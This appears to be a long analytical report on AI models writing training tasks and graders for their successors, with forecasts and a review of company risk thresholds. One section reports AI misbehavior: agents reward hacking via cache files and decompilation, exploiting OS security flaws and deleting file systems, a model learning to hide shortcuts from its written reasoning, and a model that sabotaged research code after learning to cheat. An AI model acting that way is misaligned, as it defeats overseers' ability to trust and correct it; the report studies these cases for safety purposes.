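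The general tasks came from 1,827 synthetic environments. To build one, an agent starts with a category such as travel planning, collects data from the internet into a database, and writes tools for using the data. It then writes a simple task, a program that solves it, and a program that checks the answer. The solving program can access the database only through the tools, so the task must be possible for a trainee with the same tools. If the solution fails the check, the agent corrects the solving program or the checking program. Then it makes the task harder and updates both programs, adding tools where necessary.

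In the published example, a traveler wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The spending limits for the second day depend on the price of the hotel room. If the room costs at least 800 yuan, for instance, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan. Checking a plan takes only a few comparisons, although finding one means searching through many combinations.

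This method lets a model write tasks that it usually can't solve. On a random sample of 50 tasks it had written, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 62% for GPT-5. When writing a task, the model had the advantage of starting from an easy version that already had a solution and making it harder. DeepSeek removed tasks that its model failed in all of 100 attempts, which eliminates most impossible ones. Some of the remaining failures may come from faulty checks, which were common in other AI-written environments.

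DeepSeek then ran one of the few controlled tests in any company report. It trained an early version of the model, from before reinforcement learning, only on the synthetic general tasks. The model improved substantially on τ²-Bench, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, three tests of tool use whose environments were not used in the training. Reinforcement learning on search and code alone did not improve results on these tests. So the model learned something from the AI-written environments that it did not learn from the real ones, and the AI that wrote them was not a stronger model from another company. But DeepSeek did not compare them with human-written environments of the same kind, so the experiment gives no value for M.

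### Training a model to write tasks

By September 2026, DeepSeek was training its model to write better tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes each task as a problem, an environment and a means of verification. DeepSeek rewards the model for writing tasks that are difficult and correct. When a task appears in a new training run, the system uses the new attempts to check it again. DeepSeek says the model is still far from perfect at constructing its own tasks.

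Several agents work in sequence to create programming tasks. One decides whether a project can run in a container and have its results checked automatically. It then chooses a starting point and designs the task, including what the tests should cover. Another builds the environment, writes the test code and removes traces of the solution. Other agents attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts to find factual errors, unfair requirements and opportunities to cheat in the task. A repair agent fixes any problems and sends the task back for another check.

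Some tasks come from failures that employees and outside partners report when they use the latest model in their work. The system imitates the tools they were using and turns the failures into practice tasks. TRACE finds a trainee's weaknesses in a similar way, but it uses results from a benchmark instead of people's daily work.

DeepSeek used only established algorithms to train V4.1-Flash after pretraining. It attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to the scale, variety and checkability of the synthetic data and environments. This is close to the situation that threatens the inability argument, in which a company keeps its training recipe fixed and the supply of good tasks limits its next model.

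The published scores fit this account but don't prove it. The new model far outperformed the earlier V4-Flash on long programming jobs, scoring 74.2% against 54.4% on DeepSWE and 30.0% against 7.6% on Terminal-Bench 3.0. On GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, the difference was only one point. One would expect this pattern if most of the improvement came from training on agent tasks.

But V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash and new pretraining data. Before any agent training, it scored 79.4% on a simple programming test, compared with 69.5% for V4-Flash. In the last stage of training, it also learned from more than 40 teacher models. DeepSeek shows performance rising steadily as reinforcement learning continues on the synthetic tasks, which is good evidence that the tasks help. A run with the same compute and human-made tasks would show how much of that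 rise depends on the model that wrote the tasks.

Other developers have adopted similar methods. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes building new programming environments and reworking ones that have already passed verification by giving them new tasks, adding faults or making them harder. Reusing an environment means the author model doesn't have to get a whole new project running. For reasoning tasks, the system first collects documents on each scientific topic so that the author model doesn't rely only on its memory.

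*Micius-Flash* (2026) concerns semiconductor engineering, where examples of agents at work are scarce. Its developers start with real work scenarios that experts have reviewed and have the system expand them into environments and tasks. This supports the objection that writing good tasks takes knowledge of the field, but experts may be able to supply that knowledge in a small number of examples and leave the expansion to a model. The developers also generated data for video game development and report that it was effective.

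### How well Claude directs research

The comparison covers both whether a company's model can write environments and whether it can direct research. Anthropic published some internal evidence on the second question in *When AI builds itself*.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Comparing the models with each other is more useful, because they all started with the same code.

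The April 2026 experiment in which agents designed their own research gave Claude more freedom. Its question was whether a weak model can train a stronger one without holding it back. The researchers measured success as

(score achieved − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct answers − weak model's score).

For example, if the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct answers, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. Agents running on Claude recovered 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute.

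The agents had around ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, so the comparison is unequal. Their method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. More importantly, people had already chosen the problem and written the rubric, so the agents only had to raise a single number.

Anthropic also tested models on smaller decisions. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave several models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

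Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong, these figures overstate how the models compare with researchers in general. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already good, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose Mythos Preview wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second, and let x be the share of decisions that are wrong turns. It would win more than half of all decisions only if

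0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) > 0.5,

which requires x to be above 68%. Researchers would have to be wrong about two thirds of the time. A model could still be useful as an adviser, provided that someone could tell when to take its advice.

Anthropic concludes that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. It argues that these gaps may matter less than they seem to, because most progress in AI comes from scaling things up, finding what breaks and fixing it. People could spend nearly all their time setting direction while Claude did the rest. But Anthropic has already found that human review of code became a bottleneck when Claude began writing more of it.

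The mixed results matter to the inability argument because they show that ability in AI research is uneven. By spring 2026, Claude was far better than people at one kind of engineering but still clearly behind them at choosing what to do. Anthropic's evidence includes no test of how well Claude writes environments and graders, but that work has more in common with the tasks Claude does well, at least when people have already chosen the skill to be trained.

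### When the signal is wrong

Companies also report what happens when they reward the wrong thing, which gives some idea of how much skill it takes to check a training signal.

The feature-deletion tasks for Composer 2.5 had leaks that appeared only as the model improved. In one task, a Python type checker had left a cache file. Composer 2.5 worked out the file's format and recovered the definition of a deleted function from it. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a library it was supposed to work without. Other AI agents helped Cursor find and diagnose these workarounds.

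A weaker trainee would have ignored both files, and the same tasks would have been sound. The skill needed to check a task therefore depends on how capable the trainee is. An author can delete a feature without knowing everywhere the computer keeps a copy, but a checker has to think of every place the trainee might look. This is a reason to use a checker at least as capable as the trainee, or to read many of the trainee's attempts, as DeepSeek's inspector does.

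DeepSeek had to secure the environment its agents ran in as well as the tasks. During training, the agents exploited recently published security flaws in the operating system and obtained answers from the servers that supply software packages. Some deleted essential files or the entire file system, which counted as a failed attempt. DeepSeek then restricted what each container could do and which parts of the network it could reach. This required knowledge of computer security, which has little to do with writing a good programming problem.

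*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model learned to keep quiet about its shortcuts. It discussed them openly 61% less often, which could easily have looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

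Inspecting tasks one at a time would not reveal this fault, because all the tasks and their tests could be correct. A checker would have to compare what the model wrote with what it did, and be suspicious of a measure even though it was improving. That requires understanding how training works, and is more like interpreting an experiment than proofreading a task.

The most worrying case is Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's own production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code.

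Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so testing it only in conversations would have missed the problem. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehavior, though the model still cheated. It would be hard to predict from reading the environments that this would work.

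The researchers chose vulnerable environments and told the model about cheating, so the study provides little evidence about how often this happens in normal training. It does show that a bad grader can do much more harm than wasting a few tasks. The SWE-Gym audit found that a training signal with many errors can still raise test scores. Both findings can be true, because a programming test would not detect that a model had become more willing to sabotage its developers' work.

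These cases also complicate the inability argument. A model that can write environments but can't check them well could still make its successor better at programming but less trustworthy. For a developer worried about misaligned self-improvement, such a model is worse than one that can do neither.

### The missing control group

Company reports have the advantage of describing training at a much larger scale than academic experiments. DeepSeek needed millions of containers running at once to train V4.1, while the largest self-play experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 150 steps. Companies would have little reason to keep expanding their use of AI-written environments if these had stopped being useful for large models, so their spending is some evidence that the method works, though it could also reflect how cheap the environments are.

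The results companies choose to publish are less reliable, because companies want to sell their models and attract researchers, and they would rarely announce a failed attempt at having a model write environments. Scores on their own benchmarks can also be misleading. Cursor admits that an old copy of its codebase accidentally entered the training data for Grok 4.5, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, a benchmark based on Cursor's own programming work.

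Public benchmarks have similar problems. Robinson reports that models found solutions in a project's saved history or looked up copies of the test online. Deleting the history and restricting internet access noticeably changed the scores of models from Cursor and other companies.

Companies can run controlled comparisons, as Cursor did in a separate project. It trained Composer 1.5 on users' reactions to the model's work, producing a new version about every five hours, and compared versions in live tests on users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are small but easier to interpret than the 13.8 points on Terminal-Bench, because the comparison isolated the effect of the new training. However, the training signal came from users, not from an author model.

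### What people kept and what they handed over

| Job | Composer 2 | DeepSeek-V3.2, general tasks | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the skill to train | People chose programming | People chose tool use | People chose the areas, and users' failures revealed weaknesses | Engineers specified the problems |
| Building tasks and environments | Composer 1.5 got existing codebases running | An agent | Agents, using real code and imitation tools | Agents |
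| Writing the grader or reward | Composer 1.5 wrote checks for the set-up, and people designed the training rewards | An agent wrote the checking programs | Agents designed and wrote the tests | Engineers specified how to verify a solution |
| Checking quality | Software ran the commands | Software ran the solutions and removed tasks that always failed | Agents inspected and repaired tasks | Agents tested and refined the environments |
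| Running training and deciding what to scale up | People | People | People | People |

For Grok 4.5, engineers decided what problem to pose and what would count as a solution, and agents did the rest. This split almost exactly matches the distinction between directing research and writing a training signal.

Composer 1.5 is the most interesting case for the inability argument because it was not one of the strongest models of its time. In Cursor's published results, it scored about 10 to 14 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on all three benchmarks, though the Terminal-Bench score for Opus came from the official leaderboard, not Cursor's own test. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be far from able to fully automate AI research, and Composer 1.5 was presumably further away. Yet Cursor found it good enough to prepare environments for a model that outperformed it. The agents that wrote and repaired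 whole tasks for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needed more ability than Composer 1.5 needed to prepare environments, and the model they helped train is among the better performers on PostTrainBench.

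## What environment builders and forecasters say

AI companies publish little about how they obtain training tasks or how much skill it takes to build them. Some people who build tasks for a living have described the job, and forecasters have tried to predict when models could do it alone.

### What the builders look for

Barber and Denain surveyed 18 people, nine in conversation and nine in writing. The respondents worked at leading AI companies, newer model developers, and start-ups that build environments. The start-ups often don't know how customers use the tasks they sell, so their answers are more reliable about how hard a task is to make than about how much it improves a model.

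Besides resistance to reward hacking, the interviewees wanted tasks that cover a range of difficulty. One suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, because the hardest become learnable as training goes on. But a task that the model never solves may be impossible, so a second person should first solve it without seeing the answer. Tasks should also resemble real work and draw on common skills, so that practice on one helps with others. Newer programming environments include the issue tracker and code editor that an engineer would use, as well as a bug and its tests.

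The interviewees named quality control as the main limit on growth. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check. Contractors may have a language model do the writing, and someone then has to check the result. Another founder's company could earn more if it could make more tasks at the quality its customers require. A researcher complained that people produce many useless copies of websites by letting AI write buggy code.

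The shortage is in checking tasks, so a model that writes them faster would help much more if it could also check them.

### Domain knowledge and machine learning skill

One founder said that domain knowledge and expert prompting matter more than machine learning skill for creating tasks. A researcher at one of the newer developers agreed that task writers needn't be AI researchers, and thought that a heavy user of Claude Code might know better what models can and can't yet do. The interviewees distinguished creating tasks from building the environment itself, which is mostly engineering.

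Some of these people profit from the view that expertise is scarce, since their companies sell access to it. But the researcher was on the buying side, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the claim.

This claim is about people, however. An accountant who writes accounting tasks also notices when an instruction is ambiguous or when an answer passes the test but would be useless to a client. Employers can assume that a competent adult will notice these problems, so they can hire for accounting knowledge. Language models know a lot about accounting and machine learning, but the faulty tasks in AI-written environments suggest that they notice such problems less reliably. The interviews are good evidence that task writing doesn't require a researcher's training, but they only weakly support the idea that models already have the other skills it requires.

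Another interviewee thought the best task writers are probably the people who create benchmarks that others use. METR has tested models on a similar task. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

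Writing an evaluation that METR would use is a harder test than writing most training tasks, because the evaluation has to measure something new and important, while a training task only has to teach something. The test still suggests that models are weakest at deciding what is worth measuring, which is part of choosing the skill to train.

### What a cheap task really costs

Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare, complex programming tasks reaching $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost $300,000, though one copy can serve hundreds of tasks. ClawEnvKit's model fees, by comparison, came to about 8 cents per environment.

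The price of writing a task is only part of its cost, because the trainee then has to attempt it many times. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimated this cost in 2025. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480.

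If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that paying only $100 for such a task makes little sense, because a poor task wastes far more in compute than the developer saved on writing it.

Suppose a person writes a task for $1,000 and 90% of such tasks are sound. If a faulty task wastes all its compute, each sound task costs

($1,000 + $2,400) / 0.9 = $3,778.

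For tasks that cost 8 cents to write, the cost is $2,400 divided by the share that are sound. If that share is 48%, each sound task costs $5,000, so the nearly free tasks are the more expensive ones. They become cheaper only when at least 64% are sound. This break-even point depends heavily on the compute:

| Training compute per task | Share of 8-cent tasks that must be sound to match the human-written ones |
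|---|---|
| $10 | 0.9% |
| $100 | 8% |
| $1,000 | 45% |
| $2,400 | 64% |

Mechanize's figure is probably near the high end. Attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens when Erdil and colleagues wrote, and they expected the length to grow fivefold within a year. They also used the price customers pay for a model, which can be well above what a developer spends to run it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, estimated $10 to $1,000 of compute for a hard programming task. ClawEnvKit's tasks are probably shorter than the ones Mechanize had in mind, and its 8-cent figure excludes the researchers' work on the shared services.

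The assumption that 90% of human-written tasks are sound may also be too optimistic. The 48% in the example is the share of SWE-Gym tasks that passed the audit by Zhang and colleagues, and people wrote the bug reports and tests for those tasks. If only 48% of the $1,000 tasks were sound, the 8-cent tasks would be cheaper as long as at least 34% of them were sound.

A developer can also avoid much of the waste. Eight trial attempts at a task would cost $60 at Mechanize's prices, and running them on each task would identify most of those that the model always fails. They would not identify a task that the model sometimes passes by cheating, or one whose test sometimes rejects correct work. Finding those faults takes careful inspection, but a developer who pays 8 cents for a task could spend several hundred dollars inspecting it and still spend less than a human-written task costs.

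The cost argument therefore supports spending money on quality, but not necessarily on human authors. Erdil and colleagues predicted that AI companies would move from automatically generated tasks to tasks crafted individually by full-time experts who spend months learning a field's needs. The companies have since used agents to build elaborate environments, as Cursor did for Grok 4.5. Mechanize had recommended ambitious environments but advised against automating the work of building them.

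### Greenblatt's forecast

In September 2025, Greenblatt argued that training environments had been improving all along and had probably produced a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025. He was responding to people who expected a sudden jump in AI ability once companies replaced their poor environments with good ones. In his view, a steady trend consists of many advances like better environments, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and progress would have slowed without them.

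Better environments would push progress above the trend only if companies had neglected them until then and money spent on them did much more good than it had elsewhere. Greenblatt saw little public evidence of this. He counted only about two advances in 20 years that clearly broke the trend, and the second was doubtful. Because that is still roughly one per decade, he didn't rule out another.

He didn't think money would be the obstacle either. A billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, and the largest AI companies were already spending many times that in total. Learning to make better environments might contribute more than the extra spending, although he expected this knowledge to go out of date faster than other improvements in training.

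Greenblatt expected models to take over the building of environments gradually. He guessed that they could do most of the work themselves, with people only making suggestions, in "maybe like 3 years", or around September 2028. Engineers might take a few days to build a high-quality environment of a new kind, so a model would need to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours.

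### The forecast and the newest measurements

METR measures models in these terms. It records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's *80% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it.

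When Greenblatt made his forecast, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a METR figure quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). To reach 24 hours in three years, the horizon would have to grow 58-fold, which is 5.85 doublings, or one about every 187 days. Greenblatt's earlier post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), gave doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, so the forecast assumed roughly the slower 2024 pace.

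Progress has been faster than forecast. METR's November 2026 report found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to press coverage that Faisal cites. At that pace, 5.85 doublings take 21 months, and the 80% horizon would reach 24 hours around May 2027, more than a year ahead of the forecast. Cotra's forecast for 50% horizons was also too low (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January 2026 she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, but by November GPT-6 Astra could handle tasks that take a person about a working week.

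A model's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. In an analysis of its methods, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over an hour. If Astra's curve has the same shape, and the working-week figure is its 50% horizon, its 80% horizon is about four hours. Another two and a half doublings would then bring that to 24 hours in the second half of 2027.

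These dates are uncertain, but errors in the measured horizons have a limited effect on them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic mistake in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling times by less than 10%. At the current pace, an error that large shifts the date by about four months. A change of pace would matter more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is thus much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, and GPT-5 had already passed most of the easier range.

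Performance in everyday work is much worse than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

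In October, doubling the length of a task cut the odds of success from 0.85 to 0.54. If the odds keep rising at that rate as tasks get shorter, they reach 4 to 1, or 80% success, at about 16 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives about the same figure for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. An extrapolation from METR's chart to September 2026, which Naam criticizes, gives 26.7 hours. By that estimate, models passed Greenblatt's threshold two years early, but by the companies' own data they are still far below it.

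Building an environment probably lies somewhere between METR's tasks and ordinary research work. It resembles METR's tasks when an engineer has said exactly what to build and how to verify it. Working out what would be useful to build is more like ordinary research work, where requests are vague and context is missing.

The 80% requirement may also be stricter than necessary, because a developer can throw away failures. If 46% of an agent's environments are good, and a checker keeps all of those but also lets through a fifth of the bad ones, then about 11 bad environments remain for every 46 good ones, and 81% of the collection is good. An agent can thus reach Greenblatt's reliability with checking even when its single attempts fall well short of it. Cursor's engineers and agents already built environments for Grok 4.5 in a way that comes close to his description of people making suggestions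 and AIs carrying them out, though only Cursor has judged how good those environments were.

Doubling times have shortened fairly smoothly, from 210 days over the long run to 185 in 2024, 135 in 2025 and 110 now. This acceleration has many possible causes, and it doesn't suggest that building environments has caused a sudden jump. It is close to the gradual effect that Greenblatt expected, though somewhat larger.

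### Greenblatt and Patel on expert data

In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt and the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, debated AI self-improvement. Greenblatt thought that AI able to match the best human researchers might produce four or five years of progress in one. Patel doubted it, partly because he thinks recent progress has depended on human experts. He said companies have spent tens of billions of dollars turning experts' judgement into training environments and worked examples for programming, law and other fields. He didn't see how anyone could easily have made GPT-3.5 into a good programmer without them.

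Greenblatt agreed that human work matters but thought its growth had made little difference. He thought environments had improved since 2024 mainly because companies had learned which ones they wanted and how to structure them, and had used a lot of AI labor to build them. He also thought models were good at making environments once they had been told roughly what the environment should be. He guessed that AI companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data.

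Patel replied that oil makes up only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. This is a good answer to the spending figures, because an input can be indispensable even if it takes up a small share of the budget. Mechanize makes a similar argument, that compute is worth little without good tasks. But Patel's reply doesn't show that the input has to come from people. Patel also pointed to a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, which suggests that environments are valuable but doesn't show how much of that value comes from human expertise.

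Greenblatt's best evidence is that models have improved even in fields where success is hard to check. He struggles to name such a field where progress from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos was small. He also thinks training environments look quite different from the work people later give the models, so skills must be carrying over. Patel doubts that this will extend to work like running a company or negotiating a treaty, which nobody can put in a container and repeat thousands of times. He noted that very clever people are often ineffective in fields they don't know. Greenblatt answered that a quick learner with time to practise would do well in most such fields, and that environments could train AI to learn on the job.

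Greenblatt named decisions about large experiments as the least verifiable part of AI research. A company gets only a few attempts at its biggest training runs, so a model has few chances to learn from mistakes. Companies can reduce the problem by training smaller models more often, and he believes they have. His evidence is that the price per token has not risen much since GPT-4, despite years of scaling. He also expects models to become good at finding the subtle bugs that ruin large runs, because a developer can plant such bugs in small runs and reward a model for spotting them. Choosing which large experiments to run and how to set them up may stay difficult for longer.

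This fits what companies report. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents carrying out well-defined research tasks while people set priorities, judge results and decide what to scale up. If Greenblatt is right, a model could build most of a training signal well but still depend on people for those decisions.

### An experiment that could decide between them

Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are running an experiment to measure how much progress came from data. They train some models on 2026 data with the best methods of each year since 2019, and others on each year's data with current methods. Greenblatt objected that a large effect of data would not prove Patel right. He said training text has improved mostly because researchers learned to select and filter it, which automated research could also do, and only slightly because companies paid experts to write more.

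Greenblatt suggested comparing two ways of training Mythos 5 after pretraining, one with current methods, internet data and very little expert help, and the other with 2024 methods and a great deal of expert help. He expects the first to do quite well. But the comparison changes both the methods and the amount of expert help, so it couldn't show what experts contribute to current training.

A cleaner version would start both runs from the same pretrained model, use current methods in both, and change only the amount of new expert data. If Greenblatt is right, removing the experts would cause a small loss; if Patel is right, the loss would be large, especially in fields where no program can check the answer. Mythos 5, which would write the environments, complicates the test because it has already learned from years of expert-made data, and its environments could reflect the experts' judgement.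 The best test would therefore use a field in which companies have bought little expert data. If models trained in AI-written environments then matched those trained in expert-written ones on a hidden exam written by practitioners, Patel's position would be hard to defend.

How well models can build training environments may depend on the field. Programmers have published millions of codebases with tests, so a model can build programming tasks from recorded expertise. Law and semiconductor engineering offer much less material of this kind. AI research, the field that matters most for runaway self-improvement, is probably closer to programming, because AI companies have the code and results of their past experiments. Greenblatt also suggests turning the experiments that models now run at work into new training environments.

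## How company risk assessments treat this route

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each set thresholds for AI research ability above which a model needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds are hard to apply to a model that writes reward functions and training environments as well as an expert but directs research poorly. Such a model would stay below a threshold based on the skills of a researcher, but could cross one based on the speed of AI progress if the successors it helped to train improved fast enough.

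### Thresholds for skill and thresholds for speed

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, counts its threshold for automated research as crossed if either of these is true:

- Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five
- AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration", for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research

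The uneven model could not replace the research scientists, because they decide what experiments to run, but it could still cause dramatic acceleration. Anthropic defines this as observed or expected progress at double the normal rate, and double the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

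In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in scale. At double that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

Better training signal alone would have to be very good to achieve this. Suppose it normally accounts for a share s of a year's progress, and AI authorship multiplies that share by M. Progress then runs at

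(1 − s) + sM

times its old rate, which reaches 2 only when M = 1 + 1/s. If training signal accounts for half of progress, M has to be 3. An M of 1.5 would speed up progress by only a quarter, so Anthropic's threshold would not register it.

Under the July revision, Anthropic also would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Its reason is that a steady trend might well continue without accelerating. If Greenblatt is right that better training environments help to sustain a steady trend, a model could make that entire contribution without crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the onset of dramatic self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize".

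The policy's skill threshold used to be lower. According to Anthropic's record of past versions (2026), the 2025 threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. By February 2026, the company found that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out this ability, and that doing so relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. The current version refers to the entire research staff instead.

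In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. Under the framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

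The uneven model might reach High, because building environments is mostly engineering, but it would reach Critical only if it made progress five times as fast. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, but requires them during development only if the model is Critical. A High model that is never deployed could therefore write training signal for its successor without the framework requiring safeguards. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also objects that the framework does not explain how a "superhuman research scientist" differs from a model that is superhuman at narrow research tasks, as some already are.

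Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has separate levels for speed and skill. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google's use of it to speed up AI development results in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate, at about the same cost, the work of "any team of researchers" at Google trying to improve AI capabilities.

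| Threshold | What it measures | Would the uneven model cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Skill | No |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Speed | Yes, if progress doubles and seems likely to accelerate further |
| OpenAI, High | Help given to researchers | Possibly |
| OpenAI, Critical: superhuman research scientist | Skill | No |
| OpenAI, Critical: faster generations | Speed | Only at five times the 2024 pace, for months |
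| Google, acceleration | Speed | Yes, if the acceleration is substantial |
| Google, automation | Skill | Probably not |

The last answer depends on what "any" means. If it means every team, the uneven model is far below the threshold. If one team is enough, and Google has a team of researchers who only build environments, a model that could replace that team would cross the threshold.

Google treats a model below all its thresholds as an acceptable risk, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. The strength of this inability argument depends on the list of thresholds. Google's list is more complete than one based on skill alone because it includes the acceleration level. Google also expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into its workflows, not from a single model. AI-written training signal works this way in practice.

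Thresholds based on the speed of progress are triggered late, because by the time a company can see that the speed of progress has doubled, the better successor already exists. Anthropic partly allows for this in its policy by including acceleration it expects, and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. One such threshold could be based on M, measured in a small training run.

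### Whether progress has already doubled

Anthropic may have crossed its own speed threshold. Its public Risk Report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI that was still less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

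METR then investigated for itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
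| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. That would be enough to meet the threshold, which requires only that AI be a plausible and substantial cause of the doubling. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. However, the interval for the index runs from well below 2 to well above it, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic has done so.

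METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are also the tasks that training environments teach best. A speed threshold based on benchmarks should therefore capture gains from AI-written reward functions and environments, but it might overstate how much the models have improved at vague or unfamiliar work.

These figures also don't separate the acceleration due to AI-written environments from that due to faster coding, better experiments or other causes. METR had access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and training compute, which might help to separate them. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even those who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

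### What the research tests combine

Testing each component skill separately could identify a model that is strong in some skills and weak in others before it affects the pace of progress. OpenAI comes closest to having such a test with the self-improvement index it introduced alongside GPT-5.6 in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on the index, and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. According to *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (赵志民, 2026), a Chinese introduction to self-improvement research, the index covers finding faults in research systems, speeding up chip code and training recipes, running machine learning experiments and helping to improve another model.

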